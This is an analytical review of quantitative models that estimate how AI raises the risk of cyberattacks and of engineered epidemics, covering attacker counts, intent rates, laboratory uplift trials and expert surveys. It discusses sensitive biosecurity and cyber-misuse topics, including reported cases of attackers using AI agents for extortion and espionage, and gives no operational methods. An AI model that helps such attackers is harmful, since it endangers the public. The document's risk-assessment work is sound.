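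In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed more closely with one another and gave less uncertain totals, especially for highly capable AI. They sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, which makes no sense when the system is assumed to be able to solve both.

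The human and simulated experts' estimates at the "current AI" level are not quite comparable. Because the human experts saw fewer tasks, the researchers had to use a Cybench task that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes, whereas the task used for the simulated experts took the fastest team 43 minutes. The human experts estimated more uplift even though they assumed an AI system that was less capable on Cybench. If they would also have given higher estimates for the other eight scenarios, the published results are lower than their estimates would imply.

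### What the models found

AI at the late-2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team had excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to make no real difference. The estimates rose significantly further at what the team calls the "saturated" level, where an AI system can solve the hardest selected tasks on both benchmarks.

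Estimated risk fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the estimation method also contributed. Some baseline ranges were wide, with a long tail of high values that raised the mean. The simulated experts often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean even when they saw little change in the most likely value. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers, and the same effect may have reduced the estimated uplift in other scenarios.

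The team compared the logarithms of the changes in each factor to see which factors caused the increases. In the invented example from the first section, AI tripled technical success and doubled the intent rate. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and that of 2 is 0.69, so technical success is credited with 61% of the increase and intent with 39%. With this convention, the team didn't have to decide which change came first.

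The largest contributor to the change in risk varied across the nine scenarios, and a factor that accounted for most of the change in one scenario could account for almost none in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts predicted that more attempts would raise the risk of detection and that attackers would lack the infrastructure for them. For data theft with bought passwords, AI did not improve the chance of success, but the number of attacks rose enough to increase the total risk.

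The team also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on bigger targets. It found no clear sign for ransomware, because attacks grew mainly against smaller firms. For power utilities, more attackers went after large targets, but successful attacks grew more against small ones.

The largest increase, for phishing, has the least direct support from the benchmarks. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive people, so estimators had to guess that ability from scores on technical tasks. The result may still be right, since language models are good at writing convincing personal messages, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact figures for decisions.

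### Two other designs

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also propose Bayesian networks, but for deciding when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. Their paper, for UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, criticises company safety frameworks for setting thresholds with little connection to evidence. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled one, but neither phrase specifies an amount. Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. The Berkeley team wants quantitative thresholds, so that companies and regulators can tell when a system is approaching one.

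The paper uses phishing as its example and breaks AI's effect down into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume. It also examines how AI could help stop phishing. It aims to turn such observations into measurable variables, combine them in a network and update the result as evidence arrives. This suits phishing better than relying on two technical benchmarks, because the network can draw on several kinds of evidence. The paper also considers defenders, whom SaferAI's models leave out by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defences do not change. It doesn't propose a definitive threshold, so someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

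Another approach is to measure attackers' costs. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who identified typical attacks from more than 12,000 real incidents. Experts then picked out the bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the cost of each. This shows where AI helps attackers most. To estimate yearly damage from this, a modeller would also need to know how many more attacks people launch when attacks become cheaper.

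### How the estimates have aged

In SaferAI's results, "current AI" means AI as of October 2025. The BountyBench score was out of date even then, because the benchmark's public rankings did not include newer systems, and Murray and colleagues expected their setting to understate what AI could do. Cybench scores had been rising fast. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that its developer, Anthropic, managed to run.

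AI companies have had another year to improve their systems since then, so the late-2025 estimates should no longer be taken to describe the best AI available. The saturated level is probably a closer guide to the newest systems. It assumes that AI can solve every BountyBench task and all but the four hardest Cybench tasks. The estimates at this level are higher but less certain, because the human experts' results had their heaviest tails here. The models also give the same estimates for a system that just reaches this level and one that goes far beyond it.

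Jackson and colleagues recount two campaigns, reported by Anthropic in 2025, that raise doubts about some of the simulated experts' estimates. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data and extort money from 17 organisations in a month. For comparison, SaferAI's baseline gives a ten-person ransomware gang about 13 technically successful attacks a year. The attacks differed in kind, but the case suggests that AI could increase the number of attacks per person by more than the simulated experts estimated.

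In the other case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against government agencies and technology companies. SaferAI's simulated experts had estimated that AI of about this quality would slightly hinder a top espionage unit. The campaign is hard to reconcile with that estimate, although a group can use a tool heavily without gaining much from it. Neither case provides a number for the models, because Anthropic reported them as striking examples and nobody knows how many other AI-assisted attacks failed.

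## Who could attack and who would try

SaferAI built its ransomware model around gangs that were already attacking companies. Nobody has a comparable list of people trying to start epidemics, so Righetti began with everyone who has the education and money to make an attempt, then estimated how few of them would. Government statistics support the count of people with the means fairly well, but the estimate of how many would try depends on a handful of cases and a lot of judgement.

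### Counting people with the means

Righetti starts with the United States, which publishes detailed data on degrees, and multiplies four numbers for each of his three groups.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share who could afford an attempt | 60% | 60% | 30% |
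| Multiplier from the US to the world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Product** | **87,000** | **23 million** | **192 million** |
| **Value used in the model** | **150,000** | **20 million** | **200 million** |

For the first two groups, a cohort is the number of people who earn the degree in one year. American universities award about 10,000 biology doctorates a year, and Righetti counts only the quarter or so that probably teach relevant laboratory skills.

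People aged 20 to 64 make up 45 one-year cohorts, but the older cohorts include fewer biologists. In the late 1970s, universities awarded only 35–40% as many of these degrees as they do now, so the 45 cohorts contain about as many biologists as 29 cohorts of today's size. Righetti also assumes that a biologist's training loses between 0.5% and 5% of its relevance each year as laboratory methods change, which lowers the figure from 29 to 16.

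The experts Righetti consulted put the cost of equipment between $10,000 and $100,000, and data on household wealth suggest that about 60% of Americans could pay it. Graduates are richer than average, but terrorists tend to be young and therefore poorer. Righetti gave the age adjustment only half its weight because two of the best-known lone attackers, Ted Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, were middle-aged. Ivins was a microbiologist suspected of sending deadly letters through the US mail in 2001. The age adjustment adds a judgement about who becomes a terrorist to a number meant to measure only capacity. A modeller who also based the intent rate on young attackers could count the effect of age twice.

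The United States has a disproportionate share of the world's graduates and wealth, so scaling its figures up to the world by population, which means multiplying by 25, would give far too high a count. Its share of world economic output implies a multiplier of 6.6, its share of universities three to five, and its share of virology doctorates three. These proxies come from unrelated sources and give fairly similar answers, so the actor count is one of the best supported inputs in the model. The 90% interval is 10 million to 40 million for STEM graduates and a proportionally wider 40,000 to 400,000 for biologists. Righetti raised the central figure for biologists to 150,000, partly on the basis of private estimates that he does not publish.

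The count still depends on how the modeller divides the population. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has testified to the US Senate on the subject, estimates that the United States trains at least 500 relevant experts a year, about a fifth of Righetti's figure. Esvelt counts only people who already have all the necessary skills, whereas Righetti includes people who could learn them and compensates with a lower technical success rate. Either approach can give a sensible total, but combining Righetti's count with a success rate meant for Esvelt's experts would overstate the experts' contribution about fivefold.

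Nor does a large count mean a high risk by itself. Suppose AI made ten million people capable of carrying out an attack, about ten times as many as in Righetti's first AI scenario. If the intent rate is 0.01 per million people per year, then

10,000,000 × 0.01 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 attempts per year

or one attempt in ten years. A hundred thousand capable people with an intent rate of 1 per million would make exactly as many.

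### Four routes to an intent rate

Righetti estimates the intent rate in four ways and expresses each result as attempts per million person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. The last column shows his values applied to the ten million capable people in the example.

| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | Attempts by ten million people |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | about 0.01 | one in 10 years |
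| Other rare violence | about 0.1 | one a year |
| Holders of extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | one in 5,000 years to one in 10 years |
| Surveyed experts and forecasters | 0.01 to 100 | one in 10 years to 1,000 a year |

For the first route, Righetti uses a database of attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It contains 13 cases of people who sought biological agents, other than toxins, between 1993 and 2024. About half seem to have had a relevant degree. Spreading 6.5 cases over 21 million graduates and 30 years gives 0.01 cases per million graduates per year. This could be too high, because someone who wanted a non-contagious weapon might never have wanted an epidemic. It could also be too low, because the database includes very few plots that ended at an early stage. He assumes that the two errors roughly cancel.

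A stricter count gives a lower figure. Rose Hadshar, who did some of the analysis for Righetti, went through organisations that had sought CBRN weapons and judged whether each would have pursued an epidemic if the technology had allowed it. She estimated about 2.5 relevant cases since 1970, or roughly 0.002 per million.

The second route compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence. Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killings or suicides by airline pilots who crash their planes. But he suspects that many attempts go unrecorded, so he settles on the rate at which Americans plot to assassinate their president. In his main text, he divides the 32 publicly known plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, which gives 0.08 per million person-years, and rounds this to 0.1.

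That denominator is far too small. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years makes almost 14 billion person-years, so the rate is about 0.0023 per million. His appendix gives nearly the same rate, one in 400 million. The main text seems to have divided the 32 plots by a denominator that was already for a single plot. After the correction, this method gives a lower value than the past cases do, instead of one ten times higher.

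For the third route, Righetti estimates how many people hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs that could justify an epidemic, and how many of them would act. He estimates from the sizes of online communities that about 450,000 Americans might endorse such views. Surveys about political violence suggest that 2–8% of them would support an extreme version, and he allows for up to four times as many. Crime figures for jihadist and far-right extremists suggest that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of these supporters would act in a given year. He assumes that 10–50% of the resulting attempts would aim at an epidemic. The median estimate is 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million American adults, or about 0.0005 per million.

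He treats this as a lower bound, because some attackers have no clear ideology and he covers only three belief systems. Other errors make the estimate too high. Some people in online communities are joking, and one of his figures for extremist crime includes Americans who joined jihadist organisations abroad, which takes a different kind of commitment from a month or more of solitary technical work.

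The fourth route is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which respondents estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. The typical answer for biologists was about 10 per million, which would mean 1.5 attempts a year by Righetti's 150,000 biologists. Two respondents answered one in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year if applied to the same group. Righetti thinks some respondents misread the question, so he treats the survey as an upper bound. People also find it hard to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

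### How well the chosen value fits the evidence

For STEM graduates, Righetti uses 0.03 per million, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. He doesn't say how he weighted the four routes, but 0.03 is about midway between the estimates from the first two on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the assassination figure would lower that midpoint to about 0.005.

His appendix gives a much lower estimate of the chance that a given person seriously attempts epidemic terrorism. It averages the estimates from past incidents and from beliefs to get one in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. The value in the model is above the appendix's whole interval, which is 0.0002 to 0.02 per million. If the appendix figure replaced the baseline intent rate for all three groups, and AI still doubled that rate for the two less expert groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the first AI scenario would fall from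 1.1% to about 0.04%.

The historical record is also hard to reconcile with 0.03. If that rate applied to all 20 million graduates, they would have made 18 attempts in the past 30 years. If even one attempt in six became public, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 18 was publicly known. Righetti, citing Seth Carus, who compiled a history of biological terrorism and crime, notes that few terrorists are publicly known to have sought biological weapons for mass murder, and that those few focused on pathogens unlikely to cause epidemics. So 0.03 can be right only if most attempts leave no public trace, or if the capable minority are much more willing to attack than other graduates.

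For biologists, the model uses a rate of 0.3 per million. There is even less data on them, since 150,000 people over 30 years amount to 4.5 million person-years. A single case would imply a rate of 0.22 per million, close to the value Righetti chose. Ivins might be that case, but he was never convicted, and the letters carried a non-contagious agent. With no cases at all, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of 3 divided by 4.5 million, or 0.67 per million. The record is therefore consistent with a rate twice as high as the model's or a hundred times lower.

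### What terrorists have wanted

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, asked who would cause a global catastrophe if they had the means, and observed that existential risk researchers had discussed this surprisingly little. In the late 2000s, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly objected that the US government's bioterrorism assessment emphasised vulnerabilities and severe scenarios and paid little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the threat portrayed in some well-known bioterrorism exercises as anywhere from highly exaggerated to "hysterical".

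Most terrorists have not tried to kill as many people as possible. They usually want attention or political concessions, and bombs and guns are simpler ways to get them. An epidemic would also kill their own supporters. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Lone attackers usually choose even simpler plots. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the typical American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources, and it is far from obvious that he would prefer a pathogen to a gun.

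Terrorists have sometimes left unusual weapons alone even when the materials were within reach. When ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, Western intelligence agencies feared that it would use radioactive sources on a college campus to build a "dirty bomb". The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* reports that the sources were found untouched after the city's liberation. This is better evidence of low intent than the absence of biological attacks, because lack of access can't explain it. ISIS may still have lacked the skill to handle the material safely.

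A few groups and individuals have wanted mass death, or come close to wanting it. Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce biological weapons to bring about an apocalypse, and turned to a chemical weapon after those efforts failed. Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction to defend Muslims was a religious duty (ADF, *Extremist groups seek CBRN weapons*, 2015). Torres (2018) collected 15 case studies of people with world-ending or similar ambitions, and showed that members of some online communities openly discuss using disease to reduce the human population. Righetti regards only about three of the 15 as close parallels to epidemic terrorism.

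Sceptics attribute the rarity of past attempts to a lack of desire, while others argue that difficulty has deterred people who would otherwise have tried. Experts told Righetti that Aum and Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whose work Righetti cites, warns that psychological biases distort judgements about such rare events, and that people can rely too heavily on events that come easily to mind. If difficulty has deterred attempts, a rate taken from the past will be too low once AI makes the task easier. We can't tell from past cases how much too low, because nearly everyone in them faced the same barriers. The evidence for low intent is strongest for organisations with supporters to protect, and much weaker for isolated individuals, who are the people in the model.

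### Missing plots and waves of imitation

Public databases miss plots that the attacker abandoned or that the police stopped quietly. State and local police in the United States have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the country this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought more than ten people a year actually tried to use it, over 30 times that rate.

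The same correction probably doesn't apply to the past-case figure of 0.01, which it would raise to 0.3 per million. A simple poisoning takes far less effort to attempt than an epidemic, so there should be many more abandoned or trivial attempts. The specialists' estimate is also a private impression that outsiders can't check. Failed plots can stay secret in a way that a large epidemic can't, so a modeller who raises the intent rate to include hidden failures has to make sure that the success rates also cover the people behind them.

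Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no connection to any group carried out half of them. Publicity about mass shootings and suicides seems to encourage imitation, so a widely reported biological plot might too. An average over 30 years could therefore be too high for a quiet year and several times too low for a bad one. Publicity does not always have this effect, though. COVID-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do, but it does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda think more about biological weapons.

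### States and organised groups

Quantitative models of AI-assisted biological attack have concentrated on individuals, unlike SaferAI's cyber models. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) note that headlines give the impression that AI puts sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wants to cause harm. Righetti cites their article in support of also studying state programmes and well-funded groups.

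These attackers have very different resources. Righetti cites estimates that Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on its biological programme. The lone actors he considers have between $10,000 and $1 million. More money lets a group hire specialists and keep trying for years, though it doesn't guarantee success, as Aum's failures show.

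Multiplying a large population by a tiny intent rate works poorly for states and terrorist organisations. There are only about 200 states, and whether one starts a weapons programme depends on its leaders, its rivals and its fear of retaliation, so a modeller would have to assess the plausible candidates one by one. Terrorist organisations are also few, and their members' choices are not independent because they decide together.

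Leaving groups out can matter even if they rarely attempt an attack. Suppose a group like Aum made one serious attempt every 30 years, with a 20% chance of releasing a contagious pathogen. That would add 0.0067 releases a year, compared with 0.0081 from all the lone actors in Righetti's baseline. These figures are invented, but the evidence for some willingness is stronger for groups than for lone actors. Aum was Hadshar's one strong case of a group that would have pursued an epidemic, and her possible cases included al-Qaeda and ISIS. Righetti used her findings to help estimate how often individuals would try, but his count of actors excludes all three organisations.

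## How much AI raises the chance of success

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on how long they keep trying. A risk model can therefore describe uplift with two curves that show the chance of success at each level of effort, with and without AI. The gap between the curves is how much AI adds at each level. AI's overall effect depends on how many attackers put in each level of effort.

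Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, express this as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

added harm per year = a × D × ∫ [p_AI(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and t is the time an attacker invests. The chances of success after that much time are p_AI(t) with the AI system and p_none(t) without it. The integral adds up the gap between these two chances, weighted by f(t), the probability density of the time invested, so the gap counts for more at the points where many attackers stop.

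Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. They abandon eight attempts after two months and continue the other two for a year. Without AI, the eight abandoned attempts have no chance of success and the other two have a 5% chance each. AI raises these chances to 1% and 10%. The average gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 percentage points, so AI adds 10 × 1,000 × 1.8% = 180 expected deaths a year to a baseline of 100. The abandoned attempts account for 80 of the added deaths, although AI raised their chance of success by only one percentage point.

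In terms of the five-factor chain, a combines the actor count and the intent rate, D is severity, and the curves cover both technical and operational success. The formula uses the same a, D and f(t) with and without AI. It therefore leaves out people who attack only because AI exists, people who persist longer because AI keeps them making progress, and attacks that AI makes deadlier. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think modellers can make all of them cautious. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The paper's equation for risk without AI contains the curve for unrestricted AI, apparently a misprint.

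The same curves can show the effect of safeguards. If attackers have to spend time getting around an AI system's refusals, they reach each level of success later, and the AI curve shifts to the right. How much this delay reduces risk depends on how many attackers are still trying by then.

### Most would-be attackers give up early

Righetti estimates that, of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort, about 32% last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. Each doubling of the time halves the number of people left, so the share still trying after t months is roughly 1/t, and f(t) in the formula is roughly 1/t². On this curve, a safeguard that lengthened the work from three months to six would halve the number of attackers who finish it.

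The evidence for the curve is indirect. Case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes suggest more persistence than the curve does, with 46–58% of plotters lasting three months and 5–45% lasting a year. These figures are probably too high, because public records miss most abandoned plots. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated about 35% for three months and 5% for a year. Righetti also compared the curve with how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

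The survey's median respondent thought a science graduate with no specialist training would have a 0.8% chance of mastering the technical task after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The table below combines these figures with the persistence curve and adds two hypothetical AI systems. Each raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, but one helps only people who persist for a year, while the other helps everyone who persists for at least three months.

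| How long the attacker lasts | Share of attackers | Success without AI | AI that helps after a year | AI that helps after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 68% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 17% | 17% |
| **All attackers** | **100%** | **1.0%** | **1.8%** | **4.2%** |

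The total without AI matches the 1% technical success rate that Righetti uses for STEM graduates. He calculates that 63% of their successes come from people who last at least a year, and the coarser groups in the table give 58%. AI that helps only these people adds little because there are so few of them. Even guaranteeing their success would raise the overall rate only to about 8.4%.

This is a problem for Righetti's first AI scenario, in which the overall success rate rises by ten points to 11%. He bases the increase on a hypothetical trial in which graduates work for three months, but on his persistence curve, 68% of attackers give up within that time. If the attackers who lasted three months gained ten points and the others gained nothing, the overall rate would be about 4%. With no other changes to the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic would then be 0.26%, compared with 0.47% at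 a success rate of 11%. The higher figure could still be right if those who gave up earlier also gained ten points, or if those who kept going gained far more.

The 1% baseline is uncertain. The low and high ends of Righetti's persistence ranges in the table give overall rates of about 0.4% and 2.6%. In another exercise he cites, 12 experts' estimates of novices' chance of success ranged from 0% to 5%. Righetti's rough calculation from error rates in other technical work gave 0.02%, but he treats it only as a sanity check.

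### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Early experiments on uplift tested written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND study in which 45 people worked in teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. The plans written with AI did not score significantly higher. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the p-value as 0.64, so a difference at least as large would often arise by chance if AI had no effect. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and it involved no laboratory work.

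By early 2025, AI systems were outperforming specialists on written tests. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Righetti notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory, so he helped run a trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions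 in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that stood in for the technical stage of an attack. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and the people who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, partly because far fewer people completed the tasks than the researchers and outside forecasters had expected.

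The trial provides some evidence against very large effects. A rough 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better, just short of the ten-point gain in Righetti's threshold. But his threshold allows three months, whereas these participants had 156 hours, or about one month of full-time work. At one month on the persistence curve, most attackers are still trying but hardly any have succeeded.

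Other results favoured the AI group. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect.

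Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not originally planned. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and a reduced chance of success, though the estimated probability of a benefit was about 86%. For completing the whole core sequence, the same model's estimate was 1.32, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for each of the three core tasks, which gives 2.9, would overstate the effect.

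If AI made both non-biologist groups in Righetti's model 1.42 times as likely to master the technical task, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. At the upper limit of 2.62 times, the yearly chance would be 0.23%. Both calculations leave the biologists' success rate unchanged because the trial included no biologists, even though they account for most of the baseline risk.

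### Why good answers gave so little help

Language models help novices much more with work on a screen than with laboratory work. Scale AI reports another study in which non-experts worked through ten tasks from eight sets of biology test questions, some with several AI models and others with internet search alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The study had 57 participants and used models of about the same generation as the laboratory study, so newer models can't explain the difference in results.

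The laboratory participants' behaviour suggests some explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. The models often gave wrong technical details for a task that required exact ones, and a novice would have struggled to spot the mistakes. People who used AI more did no better on the easiest core task, and the AI group found AI less useful as the eight weeks went on.

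A more experienced user might notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could therefore gain more than novices. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological fields, but the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so the trial provides little evidence about people who already have some practical skill.

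### What the result says about newer systems

The internet group's 6.6% success rate doesn't depend on any AI model, so later trials of the same tasks can still be compared with it. The trial also shows that an AI system can score high on written tests and still give novices little practical help, so modellers should be cautious about converting a newer system's test score directly into a technical success rate.

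The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the mid-2025 models and the way these participants used them. Newer systems may make fewer of the mistakes that held the AI group back, and people have had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for the most advanced AI, or what a model could do with additional tools. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. A real attacker would face more obstacles, but AI might help with some of those too.

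No published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices did a planning exercise, with no laboratory work, using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant. Because both groups had an AI model, the study measures what Beam adds to existing AI and would not detect even a large advantage of AI over the internet alone. Reflection reports that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

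### Asking experts for the total

In its July 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the total risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI at various levels of ability would change that risk. The table gives the experts' medians beside Righetti's results. The forecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI abilities.

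| Estimate | Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Baseline | 0.3% |
| Survey | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Survey | AI enables half of non-experts to make a specified virus | 1.25% |
| Survey | The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Righetti | Baseline | 0.15% |
| Righetti | AI crosses his laboratory and planning thresholds | 1.05% |

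The safeguards included measures to stop users from bypassing an AI system's refusals, and a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Developers would also have to keep the most advanced models' weights private, so that nobody could download a model and remove its protections. The surveyed experts estimated that together these measures would eliminate about nine tenths of the added risk, but nobody has tested this estimate.

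Most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. But Hong and colleagues' trial, where AI gave novices no significant advantage in completing the core tasks, also included o3. An expert who learned both facts could reasonably conclude that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it had seemed. Respondents also seem to have found these questions hard, since their median risk estimates were higher for a high test score than for AI that lets half of non-experts make a virus.

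The survey and Righetti's model give similar totals and similar relative increases, fivefold in one and sevenfold in the other. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because Righetti helped write the survey paper and used its answers when estimating several of his parameters. The survey also covers accidents and attacks by larger groups, which his model leaves out.

Putting the survey's assumption into the model gives a more revealing comparison. If half of the STEM graduates could master the technical task and nothing else changed, the model would give a yearly risk of 1.7%, about ten times its baseline. If half of everyone else could too, the risk would be 6.9%, more than 40 times the baseline. The experts predicted only a fourfold increase. They may have thought that lack of intent and the remaining obstacles would stop most of the newly capable people, or they may have adjusted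 their answers too little. A weakness of the model's calculation is its assumption that newly capable people are as likely to attack, and to get past the remaining obstacles, as those who were capable before.

For smaller changes, the two approaches can agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Raising technical success fivefold for both non-biologist groups in Righetti's model also doubles the risk, because the biologists' large contribution stays the same. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the actual trial's results and one another's forecasts.

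### The objection that the models outrun the evidence

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and concluded that it did not support the widespread concern. They found few studies, and these were often speculative and sometimes vague about their methods. They also compared four experiments with language models. The earliest had no group that used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI found no significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant.

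They also argue that information is only an early requirement for an attack, and they knew of no study that had measured how better access to information affected the later stages. Like Touzet and colleagues, they recommend analysing the whole chain of stages.

Righetti's model covers the whole chain, but it only partly answers the objection because he had to fill many of the gaps with judgement. The 11% success rate in his AI scenario is for a hypothetical system, and the one large laboratory trial found nothing close to the tenfold increase that the scenario assumes. But small experiments that find no significant difference can't establish that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues' trial, which came after the review, provides some of the practical evidence that Peppin and colleagues wanted, and its results are compatible with either no uplift or a doubling.

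Peppin and colleagues describe biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat, and they call for continued testing as models improve. The experiments they compared used GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that period or earlier, so their conclusion about "current" systems applies to models even older than those in the laboratory trial.

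## Interdiction, detection, deterrence and defensive response

Laboratory trials measure how well people do when nobody is trying to stop them. Outside the laboratory, police, suppliers, security teams and health services all work against an attacker, and most models represent their efforts as one or two fixed numbers. These defenders reduce harm in four ways. They deter some people from trying, interdict attempts before an attack takes place, and detect and contain attacks that have begun to limit the damage. They also adapt over the years as they learn from attacks.

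### Where each effect enters the equation

With these effects written separately, the five-factor chain becomes:

yearly harm = actors × intent rate × (1 − d) × technical success × unopposed success × (1 − i) × severity × (1 − c)

Here, d is the share of would-be attackers whom defences deter, i is the share of otherwise successful attempts stopped in advance, and c is the share of harm that detection and containment prevent. Unopposed success is the chance that a technically able attacker would carry out the attack if nobody intervened. Adaptation is not a separate factor because it changes d, i and c from year to year.

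In the invented example with 10 deaths a year, the operational success rate was 20%. Suppose 40% of technically able attackers would succeed if unopposed, and the police stop half of those. If AI doubled the 40%, yearly deaths would rise to 20. If AI instead helped attackers hide, so that the police stopped only a quarter of them, yearly deaths would rise to 15. A modeller who uses only the combined rate of 20% can't tell these cases apart or work out how many deaths better policing would prevent.

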